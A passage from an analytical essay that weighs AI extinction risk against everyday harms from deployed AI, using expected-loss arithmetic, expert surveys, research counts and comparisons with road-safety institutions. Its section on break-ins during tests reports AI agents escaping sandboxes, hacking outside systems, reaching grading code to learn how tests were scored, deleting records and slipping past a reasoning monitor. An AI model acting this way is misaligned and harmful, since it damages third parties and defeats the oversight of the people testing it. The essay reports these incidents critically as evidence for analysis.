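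The usual reply is that people often have to act on probabilities they can't observe directly. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages large dams, considers action when it estimates that a dam's yearly chance of failure is above one in 10,000, although no dam has stood for 10,000 years. But dam engineers can base their estimates on things they have measured, such as floods and the strength of concrete. Estimates of extinction from AI have no comparable basis. Estimates of everyday harm from AI are also poor, but better records could improve those within a few years.

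Multiplying a small probability by 8.2 billion people also makes the result very sensitive to errors in that probability. If the estimate is one in 7,000 and the true figure is one in 700,000, the expected loss falls from about 1.2 million deaths a year to about 12,000. Some critics rightly point out that the expected loss can look precise even when the probability is a guess. But their conclusion that we should ignore probabilities this small altogether seems too strong for a risk of one in 7,000. An American's chance of dying on the road in 2023 was about one in 7,500, and most people think that risk is worth wearing a seat belt for.

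### Do future generations count?

The calculation so far includes only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent all later lives. About 130 million people are born each year, so another thousand years at that rate would bring 130 billion births. If those lives count as much as present ones, extinction would mean the loss of about 138 billion lives, and the break-even probability would fall to roughly one in 119,000 a year. Even the superforecasters' estimate is almost six times higher.

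Many people reject counting future lives because someone who never exists doesn't lose anything. Others count them but give distant lives less weight, since humanity might die out for some other reason first. This disagreement is about ethics, so better data on AI won't resolve it. But the frontier-first argument doesn't depend on future lives. At the experts' estimate of 3%, present lives alone are enough to put extinction ahead of a toll as large as that from road deaths.

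### What would the next dollar do?

Priorities should depend on how much good additional effort would do, so even if everyone agreed on the expected losses, the problem with the larger loss should not automatically get the money. Spending on a small problem with a cheap solution may do more good than spending on a huge one that nobody knows how to reduce.

The cost of American vehicle standards, about $1.1 million per life saved, gives a rough standard of comparison. At that price, $1 billion saves about 900 lives. To save as many expected lives by preventing extinction, counting only people alive today, $1 billion would have to reduce the total chance of extinction by

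900 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00000011,

or about one in nine million. People who favour frontier work find it hard to believe that a billion dollars of competent research would achieve less than that. Sceptics reply that nobody could detect such a small change, and that some safety research might make AI more capable and so increase the danger. If the research raised the risk by one in nine million, it would cost 900 expected lives.

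The standard of $1.1 million per life saved may also be too easy to beat. A change to a product with a billion users can cost much less per person than a new car part, so the best work on everyday harm may save lives for far less. Additional people also tend to achieve less as more work on the same problem, and one of the two kinds of work may already be more crowded than the other.

### What 272 experts thought

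Saeri and colleagues tried to compare AI risks more systematically. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Only nine of those who gave an employer worked for a frontier AI company.

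The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments continued as before, and once on the assumption that they took "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

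| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes (95% interval) | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

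The scores are too close for the order within the top five to mean much. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed. The risks overlap, so it would be a mistake to combine these chances as if they were independent, which would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability.

Harms from wide use appear throughout the ranking. False information, which ranked fifth, means errors that AI spreads without anyone intending it. Even with precautions, five risks had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. Two of them, dangerous capabilities and weapons, fit the usual picture of frontier risk. The other three, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, depend heavily on how widely people use AI. The environmental result is among the least reliable because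 only 34 participants claimed expertise in that area.

*Overreliance* ranked much lower for severity, at 20th. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary, defines it as trusting or depending on AI too much, including emotionally. Yet overreliance ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. They may have considered harms that the severity scale doesn't measure, or specialists in overreliance may have been less worried about it than the other experts were.

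Under the study's definition, a catastrophe can be more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users lost about $83 over five years, the total would be about $100 billion, so many small harms could count as a catastrophe. However, the scale's label for losses of this size is "economic collapse", and some experts may have had a sudden crash in mind. The percentages therefore don't cleanly separate everyday harm from rare disasters.

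They also can't be used directly in the extinction calculation. A 21.5% chance of exactly a million deaths over five years is 43,000 expected deaths a year, less than 4% of the road toll. The true expected loss could be much higher, because "more than a million" has no upper limit, or lower, because the experts may have been thinking of financial losses. The earlier tournament's forecasts for an AI disaster by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but its threshold was much higher, at about 800 million deaths.

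Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no record of accurate forecasting and may have been unusually worried about AI. The researchers also didn't ask how much any particular measure would reduce a risk, or what it would cost. The study is therefore good evidence of what specialists fear, but not of how best to spend additional money.

### Break-ins during tests

The experts gave their answers before the most serious security incidents involving frontier AI. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about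 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

OpenAI's own computers were also affected. The company said that five agents had run commands on its research machines, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

Anthropic then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. It later found a fourth case. In all four, Claude models were doing security exercises without their usual safeguards. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

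Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked real systems, after it was unable to abandon its task.

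Anthropic first called these mostly operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It changed its mind after a closer analysis showed that Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence that its surroundings were real. The model usually continued even when researchers replayed the episode with clearer clues. In a simulated version of the situation, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

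Anthropic also found that the misbehaving models kept to their assigned tasks, did not coordinate with each other and did not hide what they had done. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that the safeguards in its products would have helped. But its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the problem was. One type of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described everything as simulated.

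These cases don't give a harm rate for ordinary use, such as a person asking Claude for help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. Those records came from security exercises in which the model's task was to attack. After a fourth incident turned up in records that this search had missed, the company searched 481 million records and found no others as serious, but most of those runs probably offered no chance to attack anyone.

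Controlled tests give a better idea of what frontier models can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute reported a more worrying result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken it over.

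The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so an attacker could afford to try many times. But the network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models. According to OpenAI, a model can earn that rating if it finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

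Together, the incidents and tests are strong evidence that frontier models can seriously damage computer systems, sometimes without being asked, but this evidence is much weaker on extinction. The break-ins caused no reported deaths, and the financial losses appear small compared with the A$751 million that the Robodebt scheme collected. Getting from a hacked database to human extinction requires several more steps, which weren't tested in these incidents.

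How much the incidents should raise your estimate of the risk depends on what you expected beforehand. Suppose you thought there was a 10% chance that frontier AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a 90% chance that the risk is only 0.001%. Your overall estimate would be about 0.1% a year. If you think incidents like these are four times as likely in the more dangerous case, your estimate should roughly triple, to 0.31%. If you think they were equally likely in both cases, it shouldn't change.

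### Frontier abilities reach cheap models

Dangerous abilities soon spread beyond the frontier. As the first section explained, open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking skill by months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier, on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek's model did much worse on long attacks, though, so the saving applies only to simpler work.

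Lower costs increase exposure, as the harm identity defines it, because more people can afford more attempts. Safeguards also become weaker. A company can monitor a closed model, ban users or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open models.

If the lag of four to seven months holds, open-weight models would match the hacking abilities of a November 2026 frontier model between March and June 2027. AISI warns against assuming the lag will hold, because the closed models of April 2026 made an unusually large jump and AISI's tests could not show how soon open models would match it. Open-weight models also have benefits, including privacy and the freedom to study how they work.

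The same models can also contribute to both kinds of harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to misuse Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, from scams to biological misuse. Frontier testing can therefore give early warning of harms that will later be widespread. The warning is useful only if hospitals, small firms and other ordinary users have time to repair their systems, and those repairs are part of the work on deployment.

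### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes a second link between small harms and catastrophe in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025). A *decisive* catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an *accumulative* one, many lesser harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of rights.

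If this is right, preventing everyday harm also reduces the risk of extinction, so the two sides of the break-even calculation are no longer separate. But everyday harms can only lead to collapse if they interact or damage people's ability to recover. Road crashes killed about 18 million people worldwide between 2011 and 2025 without bringing any society close to collapse.

An example shows how a threshold could arise. Suppose a country's fraud investigators can handle 1,000 cases a month. They keep up with 900 new cases a month, but at 1,100 the backlog grows by 100 every month and reaches 6,000 after five years, although no individual case is worse than before. This is still far from a catastrophe, because the country could hire more investigators. The backlog becomes harder to reverse if fraud also ruins the public finances or trust in the courts, so that the country can no longer pay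 for more investigators or persuade witnesses to come forward.

The 2008 financial crisis is a precedent for this kind of interaction outside AI. Losses on individual American mortgages were small, but they spread because banks around the world had made similar bets on mortgages and had lent to one another. Governments stopped the collapse and most economies recovered, so the crisis supports the idea that small losses can cascade, but not that the damage must be permanent.

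Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term more broadly to mean harm that develops through repeated use, whether or not it ends in catastrophe. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about a quarrel every night and get a sympathetic, acceptable answer each time, but gradually lose the ability to see the other person's side. Testing each answer separately would reveal nothing wrong. Li and colleagues call the failure to look for such patterns *trajectory neglect*, and argue that vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents draw attention away from them.

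There is some evidence of harm from repeated use, but it is thin. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), which found that flattering chatbots affected where people sought advice and how satisfying they found real social contact. In another study, however, AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. The updated report on the four-week chatbot trial described earlier found no significant effects from the assigned types of chatbot and conversation.

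Social media research adds some support for the mechanism. People who received approval for posts expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it in later posts. But the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some teenagers, negative for others and close to zero for many. Li and colleagues caution that such findings suggest what to study in AI but don't prove that AI has the same effects.

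None of these studies tests Kasirzadeh's larger claim, because a change in someone's habits over a few weeks is far from the collapse of a society. The experts' worries about concentrated power don't test it either, because they are judgements about the future. For now, accumulative catastrophe is a plausible argument with evidence for a few of its early steps. The same is true of extinction from a single frontier system, for which researchers have shown some of the necessary abilities but not the whole path. A practical advantage of the accumulative argument is that researchers could check parts of it now by following users for years and measuring whether institutions recover more slowly after each shock.

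## Does attention to frontier AI come at the expense of deployed AI?

Researchers publish little about harm from deployed AI systems, but there is not much evidence that work on frontier risk is the reason. Researchers may also neglect a subject because companies keep the data secret, nobody funds the work, or the results would embarrass an employer.

### How much research covers deployed AI?

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. To find the research on safety and reliability, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", then had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers,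 which a model sorted into eight categories. Company research concentrated on testing and on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend).

They also searched the whole collection for words that suggest high-stakes uses or risks of deployed AI. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this basis, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) matched:

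| Topic | Company papers (per 1,000) | University papers (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (6) | 53 (15) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (5) | 53 (15) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 (16) | 28 (8) |
| Finance | 9 (6) | 36 (10) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (5) | 15 (4) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (4) | 16 (4) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (3) | 16 (4) |
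| Copyright | 2 (1) | 3 (1) |

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, including those that only try to make models more capable. Strauss and colleagues also report what proportion of each topic's papers counted as safety research. Multiplying each topic's paper count by that proportion gives roughly 114 of 693 safety papers, or 16%. That is still a small share for subjects that include medicine, finance and fraud, but much larger than 4%.

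The keywords are crude as well. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper on chatbots that give patients bad advice. The finance search would include a paper on summarising company accounts, even if it had nothing to do with harm. Only 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research.

Published papers also leave out much of what companies do. For example, OpenAI's August 2026 tests of factual errors in medical and legal answers appeared in a safety document for a product launch. Google DeepMind may have published less in 2024 to protect its competitive position. The count is therefore better evidence of what the public can learn about deployed AI than of how hard companies work to make it safe.

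*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a larger and more recent count, also finds little research on systems in use. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. It put 2,182 papers under safety, defined as work on making highly capable systems safe, and 4,226 under ethics, which covers harms to people and groups. Only 0.8% of the safety papers and 4.8% of the ethics papers drew on evidence from deployed systems. That is about 220 papers in six years, or 3.4% of the two fields combined. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some papers that used such evidence.

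Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the view that the model itself is the main source of danger. Their data can't separate these causes, but the table fits the commercial explanation quite well. Relative to their output, companies published twice as often as universities on hallucinations, which annoy paying customers, but only about a third as often on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. A company also has the best records of how its product fails, and good reason to fear that publishing them will help someone sue. Universities rarely have such records, though they have less to fear from lawsuits.

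### Do warnings about extinction distract the public?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

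Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the distraction claim were true, people who had read about extinction should have given present harms lower ratings than the control group did. The differences were:

| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
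| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact is the only result that supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in a repeat test with 4,800 American participants. The published figures for that test imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, but participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them.

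Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy organisations, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern.

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi fall well short of settling the matter, though the essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats them as if they did. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public has heard warnings about AI for years. More importantly, a person can rate two dangers as very serious, but foundations have limited money and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise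 and the attention of regulators.

### Papers, money and legislators' time

Researchers' time is the easiest of these to check. If frontier safety had grown by taking researchers away from work on present harms, the share of ethics papers should have fallen. In the counts by Silva, it rose slightly:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
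| All conference papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |

The safety share grew by 5.9 percentage points, which is more than the whole ethics share in 2020. Most of that growth must therefore have come from outside ethics, and nearly 88% of the papers in 2025 belonged to neither field. The counts can't rule out that ethics might have grown even faster if safety had not become fashionable. There were nine ethics papers for every safety paper in 2020 and slightly fewer than one in 2025, so the mix of experts a government hears from may have changed a lot even though nobody left ethics.

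Few of the safety papers are about catastrophe, and 72% are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, or alignment training. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about deceptive AI, controlling untrustworthy AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The true number is higher, because researchers on these subjects often publish on websites instead of at conferences.

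The evidence on money is patchier. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced a five-year programme by ten American foundations, covering subjects such as work, education and democracy. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI* describes the first grants, which total under 4% of the $500 million pledged. The pledge came more than two years after prominent scientists and company leaders signed a public statement on extinction risk, so donors had not lost interest in AI's present effects. But nobody knows what they would have given if extinction had never become a public issue.

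Inside the companies, both kinds of safety work compete with a much larger effort to make models more capable. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If this columnist's rough estimate is even close, moving frontier safety researchers to deployed AI would add a few hundred people at most. Moving a small fraction of the engineers who build new models could add more.

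Policymakers have so far found time for both frontier and deployed AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on the most powerful models and also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. In 2025 California passed a frontier safety law and a law on companion chatbots within weeks of each other. These examples are evidence against a simple trade-off, but they don't show how many other bills failed because committees ran out of time.

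### What do frontier laws leave out?

Legislators have mostly used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models a frontier law covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must meet its heaviest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, after changes the governor negotiated, uses similar tests of compute and revenue.

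The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. It requires the makers of all general-purpose models to provide some documentation, though open-source models are partly exempt. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the maker of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can put a model trained with less compute in this category because of its capabilities or its number of users.

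A rough calculation shows how much falls below these lines. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a good laptop, might train on 15 trillion tokens. That takes

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations,

or about a fourteenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the Californian one. Statistical tools that screen tenants or predict sepsis need far less. So did the Dutch model that selected childcare claims for checking, and Australia's Robodebt system needed no training at all. A small company can also build a companion app on somebody else's frontier model without becoming a frontier developer itself.

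A law may cover a model but not the harm it causes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The billion dollars of scattered losses in Carlini's essay would not qualify, and neither would a thousand separate deaths after bad medical advice, because the harm is spread across many incidents. The European definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to public health and fundamental rights.

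Companies' own frontier safety policies are similarly narrow. According to Silva, they mostly concern weapons, hacking and loss of control, and few have a threshold at which discrimination would require action. NVIDIA's policy is an exception because it refers cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee. Cohere's policy covers harm from ordinary use.

Narrow laws aren't necessarily bad. A compute threshold is easy to check before a model is released, and it means that a start-up with a scheduling app doesn't have to write a plan about biological weapons. Other laws may cover the uses that frontier laws omit. But compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, warn that the link between compute and capability weakens as training methods become more efficient. A model below the threshold could therefore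 gain the hacking skills that the threshold was meant to cover, which is a problem for frontier safety as well as for everyday use.

### Nader's critique, applied to AI

The title of *Unsafe at any AUC* adapts that of Ralph Nader's book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of accuracy. For a medical model, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Epic's sepsis tool did much better in the company's tests than in hospitals, which shows that a high AUC in testing does not guarantee similar accuracy in use.

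Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that safety is a property of the whole system in which people use a model, including its operators, their incentives and the organisation that bought it. Their argument comes from *systems safety*, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents happen even when every part works as designed. Testing one part can't reveal a danger that arises from how the parts interact.

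One of their cases is an American health-care model that chose patients for extra help. Its developers used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. But hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Predicting spending more accurately would not have solved this. The developers had worried about bias, but they didn't see that choosing to predict spending would introduce it.

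Boeing's 737 MAX shows that evidence of safety in one setting may not hold in another. Boeing told regulators that a new flight-control system was safe, partly on the grounds that a similar one had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and two aircraft crashed. An AI company takes a similar risk when it tests a model as a general assistant and another firm then uses the model to counsel teenagers.

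Kroll and colleagues want senior staff with responsibility for safety, rewards for people who raise awkward objections, and serious reviews after near misses. They think that better benchmarks, alignment training and filters don't address most of the problem. They also reject the question of existential risk from AI because they think it concerns hypothetical inventions and draws attention away from real systems.

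The argument about whole systems is convincing, but it doesn't support that last step. Many of the disasters they discuss, such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, were rare and extreme, and people had warned about the dangers beforehand. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 also fit their account closely, because a configuration error, mistaken instructions and the models' recklessness combined to cause them. Systems safety is therefore a reason to change how we study frontier AI, but not to study it less.

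The road record also suggests that they underrate technical fixes. Energy-absorbing steering columns, unlike seat belts, saved lives without anyone having to change their habits. A model that is less likely to encourage suicide could similarly help people who use apps whose makers have no safety staff.

### The case for separate frontier work

People who work on frontier risk reply that many regulators and laws already cover deployed AI. In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, employment law applies to hiring software, and credit-reporting law covers many tenant-screening reports. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans still has to obey lending rules. But before governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023, no public body had the job of checking whether a new model could break out of a test environment or help a novice make a weapon.

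This is a good reason for some specialists to work only on the frontier, but a weaker reason to think deployed AI is adequately overseen, because a regulator with legal authority may still learn about a problem too late. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, ruled against the childcare benefits model about seven years after it came into use. General-purpose chatbots also do not fit within a single regulator's sector, since the same product may give medical, legal and financial advice.

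Frontier researchers can also point out that their methods often help ordinary users. Work on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them, came largely from alignment researchers, and users of free chatbots encounter it every day. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and found that both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, audit it and make it follow human values.

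The overlap has limits, though. Ethics researchers have studied how people can appeal automated decisions, which safety researchers hardly discuss. A rejected tenant needs a way to challenge the result, which better protection against biological misuse won't provide. The two fields can also use the same methods without sharing results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Many of these are technical papers with no obvious reason to discuss it, so the figure is weak evidence of hostility, but it does suggest that researchers could easily miss useful work.

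### What counts as AI safety?

Some of this dispute is about what the term "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They say many researchers accept this definition when asked, but in practice treat the field as the study of future catastrophes. That leaves bias, privacy and misinformation to other fields.

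Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the narrower definition has practical effects, because a field's boundaries influence which papers its conferences accept, which projects its funders consider and which experts politicians invite. If two researchers run the same experiment on a current chatbot, and only one writes that the result may apply to future superhuman systems, a funder of catastrophic-risk research may support only that one, even though the experiment is equally useful in both cases. They give no figures on how often this happens, so their account doesn't show how much money the definition has directed.

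Silva's counts give an example of how the boundary between safety and ethics research can hide their overlap. Some studies have found that filters meant to remove toxic text harm speakers of African American English, among others. This harm is a side effect of a safety measure, but the researchers framed and published their findings as ethics. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Silva's definitions assign most work on social bias to ethics, which inflates the separation between the fields, but the study recorded each paper's language independently of that label.

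A broad definition also makes sense because some dangers have a common cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text. Remedies are also easier to test on existing systems than on hypothetical ones. For these reasons, Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Fearnley and Habli (2025) show in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that both sides have already broadened the meaning of "safe". In traditional safety engineering, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Discussions of AI have extended this definition to cover social injustice, human extinction and milder effects on mental wellbeing. A broader meaning helps people recognise harms they used to overlook, but it can make the word too vague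 to guide an engineer.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They argue that work on catastrophe would still get priority whenever it promised to prevent more harm, but would no longer get it automatically. That is fair in principle, but it requires funders to compare the two kinds of work on a common scale. Two funders could adopt the same definition of AI safety and still spend their money very differently if one puts the chance of extinction this century at 3% and the other at 0.38%.

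## Which of the institutions that made roads safer exist for AI?

Most of the institutions that made roads safer have some counterpart for AI. But the strongest counterparts cover driverless cars, and many of the others bind only the developers of the largest models. Europe's main rules for everyday uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, don't apply until December 2027. Some of the AI institutions have changed what AI companies do, but nobody has yet shown that any of them has reduced harm.

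| Function | What exists for AI in December 2026 | Main gap | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm data | Compulsory reports for automated vehicles, medical devices and the largest models | Few reports on everyday uses, and almost no figures on exposure | Helps regulators find vehicle defects |
| Investigation | Crash investigators for vehicles, private evaluators for other AI | No public body dedicated to chatbot or agent failures | None for chatbots |
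| Standards | European bans and labelling rules, state laws on companion chatbots | European high-risk duties postponed | Too early to tell |
| Recall | Vehicle recalls, European powers over models, one improvised US order | Downloaded open-weight models are out of reach | Companies withdrew or updated products |
| Liability | Suits by states and private plaintiffs | Victims who don't know that AI harmed them | Some companies changed their practices |
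| Insurance | Some cover and some exclusions | Little data on losses | None |
| User rules | Staff training, age limits, professional discipline | No licence for general use | Very little |

### Harm data

The strongest reporting rule for AI covers automated driving. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, they have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Companies with driverless cars must also file monthly reports on many minor crashes. NHTSA searches the reports for patterns that suggest a defect, which can lead to a recall.

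The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so NHTSA can count crashes but can't calculate a harm rate. The insurers' study of Waymo could calculate one only because Waymo publishes its mileage. Monthly mileage figures from each company would fill most of this gap.

Reports on driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver, are less reliable. Many privately owned cars transmit little data, so the manufacturer may never learn that the system was on during a crash. A company with good crash data can therefore look more dangerous than one with poor data. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report an assisted crash just because a car needed a tow. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* argued that the government should have been strengthening the programme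 instead.

NHTSA wanted to reduce paperwork, and now estimates that it takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. That is roughly ten full-time jobs across the whole industry, so compulsory reporting can take little work. However, a crash is much easier to recognise than a wrongful rejection by a screening tool.

Other reporting duties cover some medical software and the most capable models:

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report |
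|---|---|---|
| US medical-device rules | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report dangerous malfunctions |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the models | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of the systems | Deaths, serious harm and breaches of fundamental rights |
| California's frontier law | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days |
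| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |

The medical rules don't apply when a general chatbot gives bad advice about a medicine, because nobody sells the chatbot as a medical device. Even with regulated software, hospital staff can report a missed diagnosis only if they later notice it.

The EU's reporting duty for high-risk AI systems has little effect yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the EU has postponed three sections of the AI Act, including the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty is in another part of the Act, but it can hardly bind anyone until those rules apply.

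California's law requires reports only for a narrow set of incidents, most of which involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the law would have required a report on the break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt.

The social scientists Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for wider reporting in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, because training compute is a poor guide to the danger from an AI agent, which depends more on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. The developer of an open-weight model also can't see what happens after people download it, so companies further along the supply chain would have to report too. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released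 such a worm, the model's developer might find out only after most others had.

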